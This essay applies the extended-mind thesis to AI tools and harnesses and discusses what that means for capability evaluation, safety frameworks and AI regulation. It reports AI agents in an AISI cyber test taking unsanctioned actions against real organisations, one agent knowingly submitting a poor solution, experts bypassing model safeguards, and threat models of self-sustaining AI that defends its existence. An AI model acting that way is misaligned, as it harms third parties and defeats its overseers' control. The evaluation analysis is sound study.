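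Clark's reply answers the joke, since neurons can't add either. But he still has to say which parts belong to the thinking system, and the example of the nerve and the muscle shows that close interaction isn't enough to make something part of it. He calls his conditions for belonging "rough-and-ready".

Adams and Aizawa's proposal would be hard to apply to AI. They suspect that only brains have the right kind of representations, in which case a bare language model might fail their test just as a search engine would. A tester who wants to count a model's weights as part of its mind but exclude its notes needs a criterion that separates one part of a machine from another.

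Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, accepts that people rely heavily on outside aids but thinks the aids are not part of the mind. He calls this view *embedded* cognition, and argues that it explains the same facts without changing what we mean by a mind so radically. In a conversation, for example, each speaker has to keep track of what both have said. Someone who did this in a notebook would be constantly writing and turning pages, and could not keep the conversation going. Rupert concludes that internal and external memory work too differently for science to treat them as one kind of thing.

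Clark replies that the processes inside the brain are a mixed collection too, and that only research can show whether one science could cover processes both inside and outside it. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, identifies a deeper difficulty in deciding how much detail to include when describing the job that a notebook and a memory are supposed to share. If the job is just storing and retrieving information, a library does it too, but if it includes the quirks of human recall, such as remembering the first and last items on a list best, no notebook does it.

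### Does Otto know every phone number?

If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it's hard to see why the phone network isn't. Critics call this problem *cognitive bloat*. In Rupert's example, Otto can always call directory assistance, reaches it easily and trusts what the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already has a true belief about the phone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd.

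The fourth condition solves this, because Otto never accepted those numbers. But Rupert argues that it also weakens the case for an extended mind. Conscious acceptance happens in the head, so the head would have a special status, and it would be more natural to say Otto uses his notebook than to say the notebook is part of his mind.

Defenders of the extended mind can accept that the head has some special status. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* recounts Clark's later view that the organism remains the core and most active part of the system even when its thinking extends beyond it. Clark and Chalmers also accept that some borderline cases may have no definite answer. The phone directory shows that the first three conditions aren't enough, but Otto's notebook meets all four.

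### A language model with a notebook

Clark has also applied his ideas to machines, describing neural networks that consult an outside store, such as a map of the London Underground, as "extended computing" systems. According to *The Library Theorem* (2026), he argued in 2025 that language models are candidates for the kind of coupling the original thesis describes. The paper itself treats a model with an indexed set of files as a different cognitive system from the model alone, provided that the model consults the files.

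In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe "Digital Andy", a system they built from GPT-3.5 and a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. An app retrieves material from the database for each question. When asked who Otto is, the model without the database gave the Germanic origins of the name, but with the database it identified him as the man with the notebook.

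But the model could answer correctly without the database if the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, so some of the information must already have been in its weights. Smart and colleagues don't think this overlap matters as long as the model uses what the app retrieves. Someone who can do long multiplication in their head may still choose to do it on paper.

Smart and colleagues were more troubled that the app did the searching. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the app gives Digital Andy passages it didn't request. Since the app calls the model, one could just as well say that the model is part of the app. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and that they don't all agree on how much the problem matters. The problem disappears when the model decides whether to search, as current agents do.

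A memory probably doesn't have to be deliberately recalled to count as part of the mind, since people's memories often come to them unprompted. A harness that puts an agent's notes into every session makes them more reliably available than one that leaves the model to look them up, yet only the second would pass a test that requires deliberate recall.

*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes speed as the criterion. A store counts as part of an agent's working memory if using it takes little time compared with a step of reasoning. A store inside the agent's own process takes about 100 microseconds and can qualify, but one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds and remains an external tool. Clark and Chalmers are less strict. In their Tetris example, using a button to rotate a shape takes nearly three times as long as using the networked store, and they say that a person whose memory is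 poorly connected to the rest of her brain still has beliefs.

### Search, code and notes

Web search meets the conditions poorly. Some harnesses don't offer it, and models that have it often answer without using it. An agent also shouldn't trust every page it finds.

Suppose, though, that a model always searched and always believed the result. The medical research model that dropped its own reasoning to copy an answer from Chegg came close to this. Such a model could meet the first three conditions, but it would be odd to say that it had known the answer before opening the page, since web search is a way of consulting what other people know. The fourth condition correctly excludes this case, because the model had never accepted the answer before and had no part in putting it on the page.

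A code interpreter is harder to judge because the conditions concern stored information, and an interpreter mainly carries out instructions. The Tetris button is a better comparison. If a model checked a thousand numbers one by one in its private reasoning, testers would count that as reasoning. By the parity principle, a program that does the same checks is part of the model's thinking while the program runs, at least if the interpreter is always available to the model.

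However, the principle may count too much as part of the mind. A model could download a chess engine and let it choose every move. Choosing a chess move in one's head is certainly thinking, so the principle would seem to make the engine part of the model's mind, even though the model contributed nothing to the choice. Rupert's view avoids this result by treating both the engine and a program the model wrote as tools. The case for including the interpreter is therefore stronger when the model wrote the program, but it is still open to dispute.

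A notes file that an agent writes and rereads by itself is the closest match to Otto's notebook. The agent can open it whenever it needs to. It is an open question whether a model consciously accepts anything, but the entries at least come from its own earlier conclusions.

The harness affects whether the file meets the first condition. Anthropic's standing instruction to check the memory folder first makes consulting it routine. An agent that checks the folder only occasionally is more like someone who says "I don't know" without checking their diary. Clark and Chalmers say that such a diary is less clearly part of what the person believes.

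An agent also has good reason to question what it reads in a file that other people or agents can edit, so a shared folder probably fails the trust condition. A private file that the agent always consults meets all the conditions as well as Otto's notebook does.

There is therefore no single answer to whether tools are part of the AI. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* describes a framework for language agents that makes a similar distinction, treating a search of a memory database as an action on the agent's internal representations and browsing a website as an action on its environment.

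### Three questions about a calculator

Burnell and colleagues worried that crediting a model with its tools would be like saying that a calculator makes its owner more intelligent. That comparison combines three questions: what the person can do alone, what the person and the calculator can do together, and who deserves the credit.

Suppose Ann and Ben each try 20 word problems. Ann is quick at arithmetic, while Ben is better at working out which calculation a problem needs. Without calculators, Ann solves 14 and Ben 10. With calculators, Ann solves 15 and Ben 18. The calculators reverse their ranking, but they haven't changed what Ben can do alone, since he would go back to solving 10 without one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) makes much the same point about a shopping list, which doesn't expand anyone's biological memory.

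Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis can agree with all of this. The system that improved is Ben and the calculator together. Trott suggests asking what is part of a given cognitive system instead of what is part of a mind, which makes it easier to say which system a score describes.

Who deserves credit is also a separate question. Ben deserves credit for choosing the calculations, and the calculator's designers deserve some for the arithmetic, whether or not the calculator is part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers would count the imagined brain implant as part of its owner's mind, but its makers would deserve much of the credit for how well it rotates shapes. A researcher can deserve credit for a clever web search even if the web is not part of the researcher's mind.

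Confusing the first two questions has practical consequences for AI. Trott points out that if a model gets its sums right only with a calculator, the claim that "language models can do arithmetic" is at best incomplete. A mathematics tutor built on the bare model would make arithmetic mistakes.

The distinction also matters for science, because researchers want to know whether learning from language alone is enough to develop *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. A bare model's success is evidence that language is enough, while success only with an added memory system suggests that something more is needed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that studies of "cognition" in language models examine different units, and that an ability missing from the bare model may appear once researchers add a harness.

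### Why a test can bar part of a mind

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that the notebook is part of Otto's mind, a doctor who wants to know whether his Alzheimer's has got worse would still take it away before testing his memory. With the notebook, he might get the same score every year while the disease advanced. Similarly, an optician covers one eye to test the other, though both belong to the patient. Clark and Chalmers say that the package of abilities a person carries everywhere is "of interest in its own right".

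The extended mind thesis limits what the doctor can conclude. The test can show that Otto's biological memory is failing, but not that he doesn't know where the museum is. The same limit applies to GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage.

A test can allow tools even if its designers reject the thesis. Driving examiners let candidates wear glasses because the test is of driving, not eyesight, and a licence can require the driver to keep wearing glasses.

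Removing a tool can still disturb the ability the tester wants to isolate. Clark and Chalmers argue that people's brains develop around the aids they grow up with. A model trained to rely on search is in a similar position. Taking search away is like covering one of a person's eyes, which is a fair way to test how sharply the other eye sees but a poor way to test how well the person catches a ball.

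## Which unit matches the systems that could cause serious harm?

Testing a model without tools can show what the model does on its own, but people who assess risk usually want to know what a person or company could do with it after adding whatever tools they could get. That depends on who has the model and how much of the system around it they can change.

### Dangers that could arrive before AGI

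Near the end of "A Definition of AGI", Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI, some of which they say "can arrive before or after AGI":

- *Pandemic AI* could engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that might cause a pandemic.
- *Cyberwarfare AI* could design and carry out sophisticated campaigns against critical infrastructure, such as energy grids.
- *Self-Sustaining AI* could operate by itself indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence.
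- *Recursive AI* could do all of AI research and development without people, and so produce much more advanced AI.

They also define superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people at nearly everything, and "Replacement AI", which would do almost all work, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than people.

If a dangerous system can arrive before AGI, the AGI total can't be a measure of risk. Hearing, vision and speed make up 30 of its 100 points, and a system could score zero on all three and still break into a power company's network. A system with all 100 points might lack that ability, as most well-educated adults do.

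None of the definitions has a rule about tools, but a bare model couldn't meet the four in the list. A cyber campaign requires a way to send commands, producing a pathogen requires a laboratory, and operating indefinitely requires somewhere to keep records. An agent that ran for a year using a notes file would score zero for long-term memory storage with its tools off, but it could still be a Self-Sustaining AI.

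### Four routes to harm

Serious harm could come from a developer's own agents, from a customer using a commercial product, from someone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights, or from many agents working together. A bare-model score is wrong in a different way for each:

| Who has the AI | What they can use | A bare-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Its developer | The newest models, internal tools and company permissions | Understates ability and leaves out permissions and monitoring |
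| A customer | A product with tools and safeguards, or the model in the customer's own harness | Can be too low or too high |
| Someone with the weights | The model, retrained at will, in any harness that anyone builds | Understates the danger, and more so as harnesses improve |
| Anyone running many agents | A group that divides the work or makes many attempts | Understates the danger |

A developer can use a new model internally before releasing it, running it in the company's own harness with access to the company's code. The model's permissions then matter as much as its ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, partly because it found no risk-critical changes to the model's "affordances", meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. If OpenAI had given the same weights control of its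 computing clusters, METR would have had to reassess the risk.

Agents can also cause trouble during testing. On July 28, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. It had run one security challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, which a bare model could have written about but not carried out.

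A bare-model score can understate what a customer can do with the product, because the product includes search and code, or overstate it, because the provider's safeguards block some uses. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consulting firm Booz Allen describes giving one attack task to two OpenAI models. The general model refused, and a version tuned for cybersecurity complied. By October, every leading American provider that Booz Allen tested was restricting autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. But models that refused to carry out an attack would still help find the weakness that makes one possible.

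Safeguards are part of the system, so an assessor also needs to know how hard they are to bypass. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), experts needed 40 times as much effort to bypass one model's safeguards as they had needed for another model released six months earlier. They still found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

With a commercial product, the person using it is often part of the system that could cause serious harm. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol in virology. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who had only the internet. Testing the model alone or as an autonomous agent wouldn't have measured this difference.

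Someone who has a model's weights can train out its refusals and use it without being monitored, and no company can withdraw it. In its October update, Booz Allen gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, 70 out of 100 for carrying out attacks. The previous Chinese best was 47 and the American best was 86. A bare-model score can still exaggerate the danger from a thief who lacks the hardware to run a large model or the skill to direct it, but a developer can't choose who steals the weights.

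A group of agents can gain ability from how it is organised. *What is AI scaffolding?*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, describes research in which networks of up to a thousand agents outperformed individual models.

Running more agents also raises the chance of success. If one agent succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 50 independent agents succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would usually be lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and a failed break-in may alert the defenders. Even so, a test result of 5% for a single agent would understate what the group could do.

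### How much can people add after training?

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of selecting the best of several answers, and ways of generating better training data. Because each helps with different tasks, they converted them all into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model with a web browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the computing power, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

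"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) reviews improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. It estimates that most of them improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The paper reports no new experiments, and the models of 2023 did not reason at length before answering as current ones do. Its cost estimate is probably less dated than its estimate of the gains. Fine-tuning a model to use such an improvement typically cost less than 1% of the original training, so many people besides the developer could afford it.

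AISI later compared models in a minimal harness with the best harnesses built by outsiders, using a public set of software engineering tasks. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period, a new model in the minimal harness did not match the previous generation's best agent. By late 2025 the gap was narrowing, but AISI couldn't tell whether harnesses had started to matter less or the tasks had become too easy to show a difference.

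METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the two commercial harnesses outperform METR's own. METR reports a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. It usually uses one of two harnesses, ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a simple agent loop. In Triframe, one agent advises on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the highest-rated one is carried out. Claude Code and Codex have much longer instructions, and each developer had tuned its harness for its own models.

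METR found no significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe for GPT-5. It resampled its results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons each time, a method called bootstrapping. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of these samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%.

One likely reason is that companies designed these products for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. When METR quadrupled Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens, the preliminary result barely changed.

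The comparison covered two models from 2025, and METR says its versions of the commercial harnesses were still rough. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained for use in Codex, might have done better there, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Other comparisons have found much larger effects for some model-harness pairs, so a tie for Opus 4.5 doesn't guarantee a tie for the next model.

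The comparison is also between two working harnesses, so it shows little about the difference between a simple loop and no harness. For these two models, a simple loop seems to have been enough to bring out most of what they could do on software tasks, but a bare model would fail nearly all of METR's tasks because it couldn't run anything.

According to the post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, much of the real-world improvement in AI coding during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and METR's harness was "almost certainly worse" than either. A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR had tested both, along with harnesses from the research literature.

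METR's usual procedure answers part of the objection. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting the best performance they can from a model through prompts, tools and the choice of harness. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks. They use this set to choose a harness, which may be Claude Code or Codex, and to fix spurious failures. They then run the full test on problems they didn't use for tuning, with six attempts at each task.

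### Budgets can hide ability

Even with a good harness, an agent will score low if the tester stops it too soon. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on their private cyber tasks (AISI, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, March 2026). Models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

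Such a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a determined individual could pay for many. But each doubling of the budget raised success by about the same amount, so each further gain cost twice as much as the one before.

AISI gave the agents a compaction tool so that they could use budgets as large as 50 million tokens. Its researchers couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the harness and how much from the model. In the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, which suggests that the ability to use a long run well depends partly on the model.

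In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported a larger effect. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, so the sevenfold increase was equivalent to about 13 months of new models at that rate. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper when measured at 50 million tokens. Testing every model with a small budget would therefore have underestimated both current capability and the rate of progress.

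Extra budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. METR's evidence suggests that very long runs don't help on some software tasks either.

The best models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. AISI said in May 2026 that its 2.5-million-token cap and simple harness were artificially limiting its results. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable for a similar reason. So an evaluator can know that a score is too low but lack a test hard enough to give a more accurate one.

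### The harness that upset a ranking

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* ranked 18 American and Chinese models on how far each could get through a realistic cyberattack. The test was close to a bare-model test because each model controlled a computer by issuing one command at a time, with no menu of tools and no supporting software. Booz Allen judged the results from the network's logs and ignored the models' reports of what they had done.

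Claude Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, ahead of Grok 4.5 with 49. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reported that the model "rivaled" Mythos. The firm concluded that the unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full system of model, harness, tools and autonomy.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the harness closed a 67-point gap. That is doubtful, because the index averages two scores, one for finding vulnerabilities in software and one for carrying out an intrusion. Sonnet 5 got 0 on the first and 27 on the second. If the harness had raised only the intrusion score, even to a perfect 100, the index would have been 50, far below the 80 needed to close the gap.

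So either the harness also helped Sonnet find vulnerabilities, or Booz Allen was comparing only the intrusions, where Mythos had led by 59 points. The second seems more likely, because the firm was discussing models that stalled just short of taking over the network. Its findings gave no score for Sonnet with the harness, so readers can't tell which is right.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. The Next Web points out that the company launched the index alongside a product meant to disrupt autonomous attacks. But the result is consistent with AISI's evidence that models keep improving at cyber tasks when a harness lets them work for longer.

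Someone grading Sonnet's intelligence would have to allow for what the harness's designers knew about intrusions, but the network's owner has no reason to care whose knowledge it was. The risk depends on whether people who want to cause harm could get the same combination of model and harness, and Booz Allen calls the engineering involved inexpensive and widely available.

Booz Allen strongly suspects that some Chinese or open models could already complete a whole attack in harnesses tuned for them, but it hasn't tested those combinations. Its October update expanded the index to 30 models, still tested without harnesses, and ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Anyone using the index to decide which models to worry about is therefore relying on a ranking made under conditions that the firm itself says materially understate the risk.

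### Why still test the bare model?

A developer can fix its harness, withdraw a tool or close an account, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied. So for decisions about whether to release the weights or how heavily to guard them, it seems natural to test the weights.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights will use them with the best harness available, so the evaluator should do the same. The evaluator also has to allow for harnesses that don't exist yet, and so assume that the result will be out of date within months. A bare-model score doesn't avoid this problem, because it leaves out the harness, which is the part that will change.

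Weights also outlast harnesses, which engineers rewrite constantly. A tester can repeat a bare-model test years later under nearly the same conditions, which makes it easier to compare results and track progress. AISI's results on budgets weaken this advantage. If newer models gain more from the same extra resources than older ones, a test that withholds those resources will understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last.

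A bare-model test can also show where a system is likely to break. If an agent remembers its goals only through a notes file, losing the file will stop it, and the company running the agent can design around that. Booz Allen makes the related point that an organisation can govern tool access and permissions even when it can't change the underlying model.

Knowing about a weakness in the bare model only helps people who control the system. The weakness is a poor safeguard against anyone who is free to make up for it with tools. A government that took comfort from a model's poor memory, for example, would be relying on nobody ever giving the model a database.

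Bare-model tests may be most useful for finding out what a harness can't easily supply. In Booz Allen's tests, nearly every model could spot a flaw that testers had planted in a small program. Only Anthropic's leading models identified a real, previously unseen flaw in a large one, and only Claude Mythos understood it well enough to exploit it. If that kind of insight has to come from the model, evaluators can tell which weights most need guarding by finding out which models have it. They could check whether it does by giving the weaker models good harnesses and seeing if they still fail.

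### What the developers' frameworks require

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model acquires them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) aims to measure the full ability that the relevant attackers could get from a model. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses, along with the best harnesses available at the time. Under the framework, OpenAI should therefore be assessing a tool-augmented system, although the text refers to models.

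OpenAI also describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The blog AI Lab Watch objects, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the whole point of these tests is to find an upper bound. Both are right. A test can show that an agent is able to do a task, but an agent that fails might still succeed with a different harness or a larger budget. To conclude that a model is safe, an evaluator needs something more, such as evidence that the score has stopped rising as the budget grows, or a warning level set well below the point of real danger.

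OpenAI has since acted on this uncertainty. On August 7, 2026, before releasing Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" level. "Cannot rule out" is a better standard for this purpose than "has demonstrated", because weak elicitation then counts against a claim of safety.

A gap remains because the company that would have to delay a product also decides how hard to test it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found that the frameworks give companies wide discretion and little independent oversight. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated risk officer. A tester who picked a poor harness, by accident or on purpose, might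 never have to explain the choice to anyone outside the team.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, so a promise about how to test a model could change with any revision. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times since the first version in September 2023. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, provides for regular Risk Reports and outside review of them.

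### Models and systems in law

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. It becomes part of an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act's safety duties for the most advanced AI fall on the companies that provide the models. These duties generally apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (METR, 2026).

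The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, spells out how a company can meet those duties. Its testing rules take account of the system around the model. Evaluators have to elicit a model's abilities with suitable tools and scaffolding, and to match what the relevant misusers could achieve. They should have enough computing power, a version of the model with minimal safeguards where security permits, and ideally at least twenty business days with it before release. Outside evaluators should examine each new frontier model, then re-examine a company's most capable models at least every six months, because a harness built six months later may get more out of the same weights.

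The compute threshold is weaker. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the EU threshold, and someone adds a tool with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the tasks where the tool helps, the system performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold, but only the original training counts under the law. BlueDot Impact raises the same problem about compute thresholds in general. The EU's AI Office can decide to cover a model below the threshold, but it would first have to find out what people had built with the model.

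People who build harnesses usually haven't trained a model, so the duties on model providers don't apply to them. If they sell the finished system, they may have duties as its provider, but the strictest of those depend on the system's purpose, such as screening job applicants. A general agent that is unusually good at hacking could therefore avoid testing for catastrophic risks under both sets of rules, if the model's provider tested it only with older tools and whoever added the new ones had no duty to test for those risks.

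The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The definition could therefore exclude agents that a developer runs on an unreleased model for its own research.

American state laws do better on that point. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report every three months on catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect in January 2027, largely follow SB 53.

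But the state laws let each company decide, in its own framework, how to assess its models. From 2028, the Illinois law will require the large developers it covers to hire independent auditors every year. The auditors will check whether a company followed the required process, not whether its models are safe. A company whose framework called for a short test in a basic harness could pass the audit by running that test.

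Lawmakers agree more about protecting weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that nearly all require security measures, including protection against the theft of weights. These measures suit the danger from stolen weights well, but they can't help once a company has published its weights.

These laws fit groups of agents worst, because the thresholds and the main testing duties concern one model and its provider. If a criminal ran several hundred agents on models from four companies, each company could have tested its own model properly, but none would have been responsible for testing the group.
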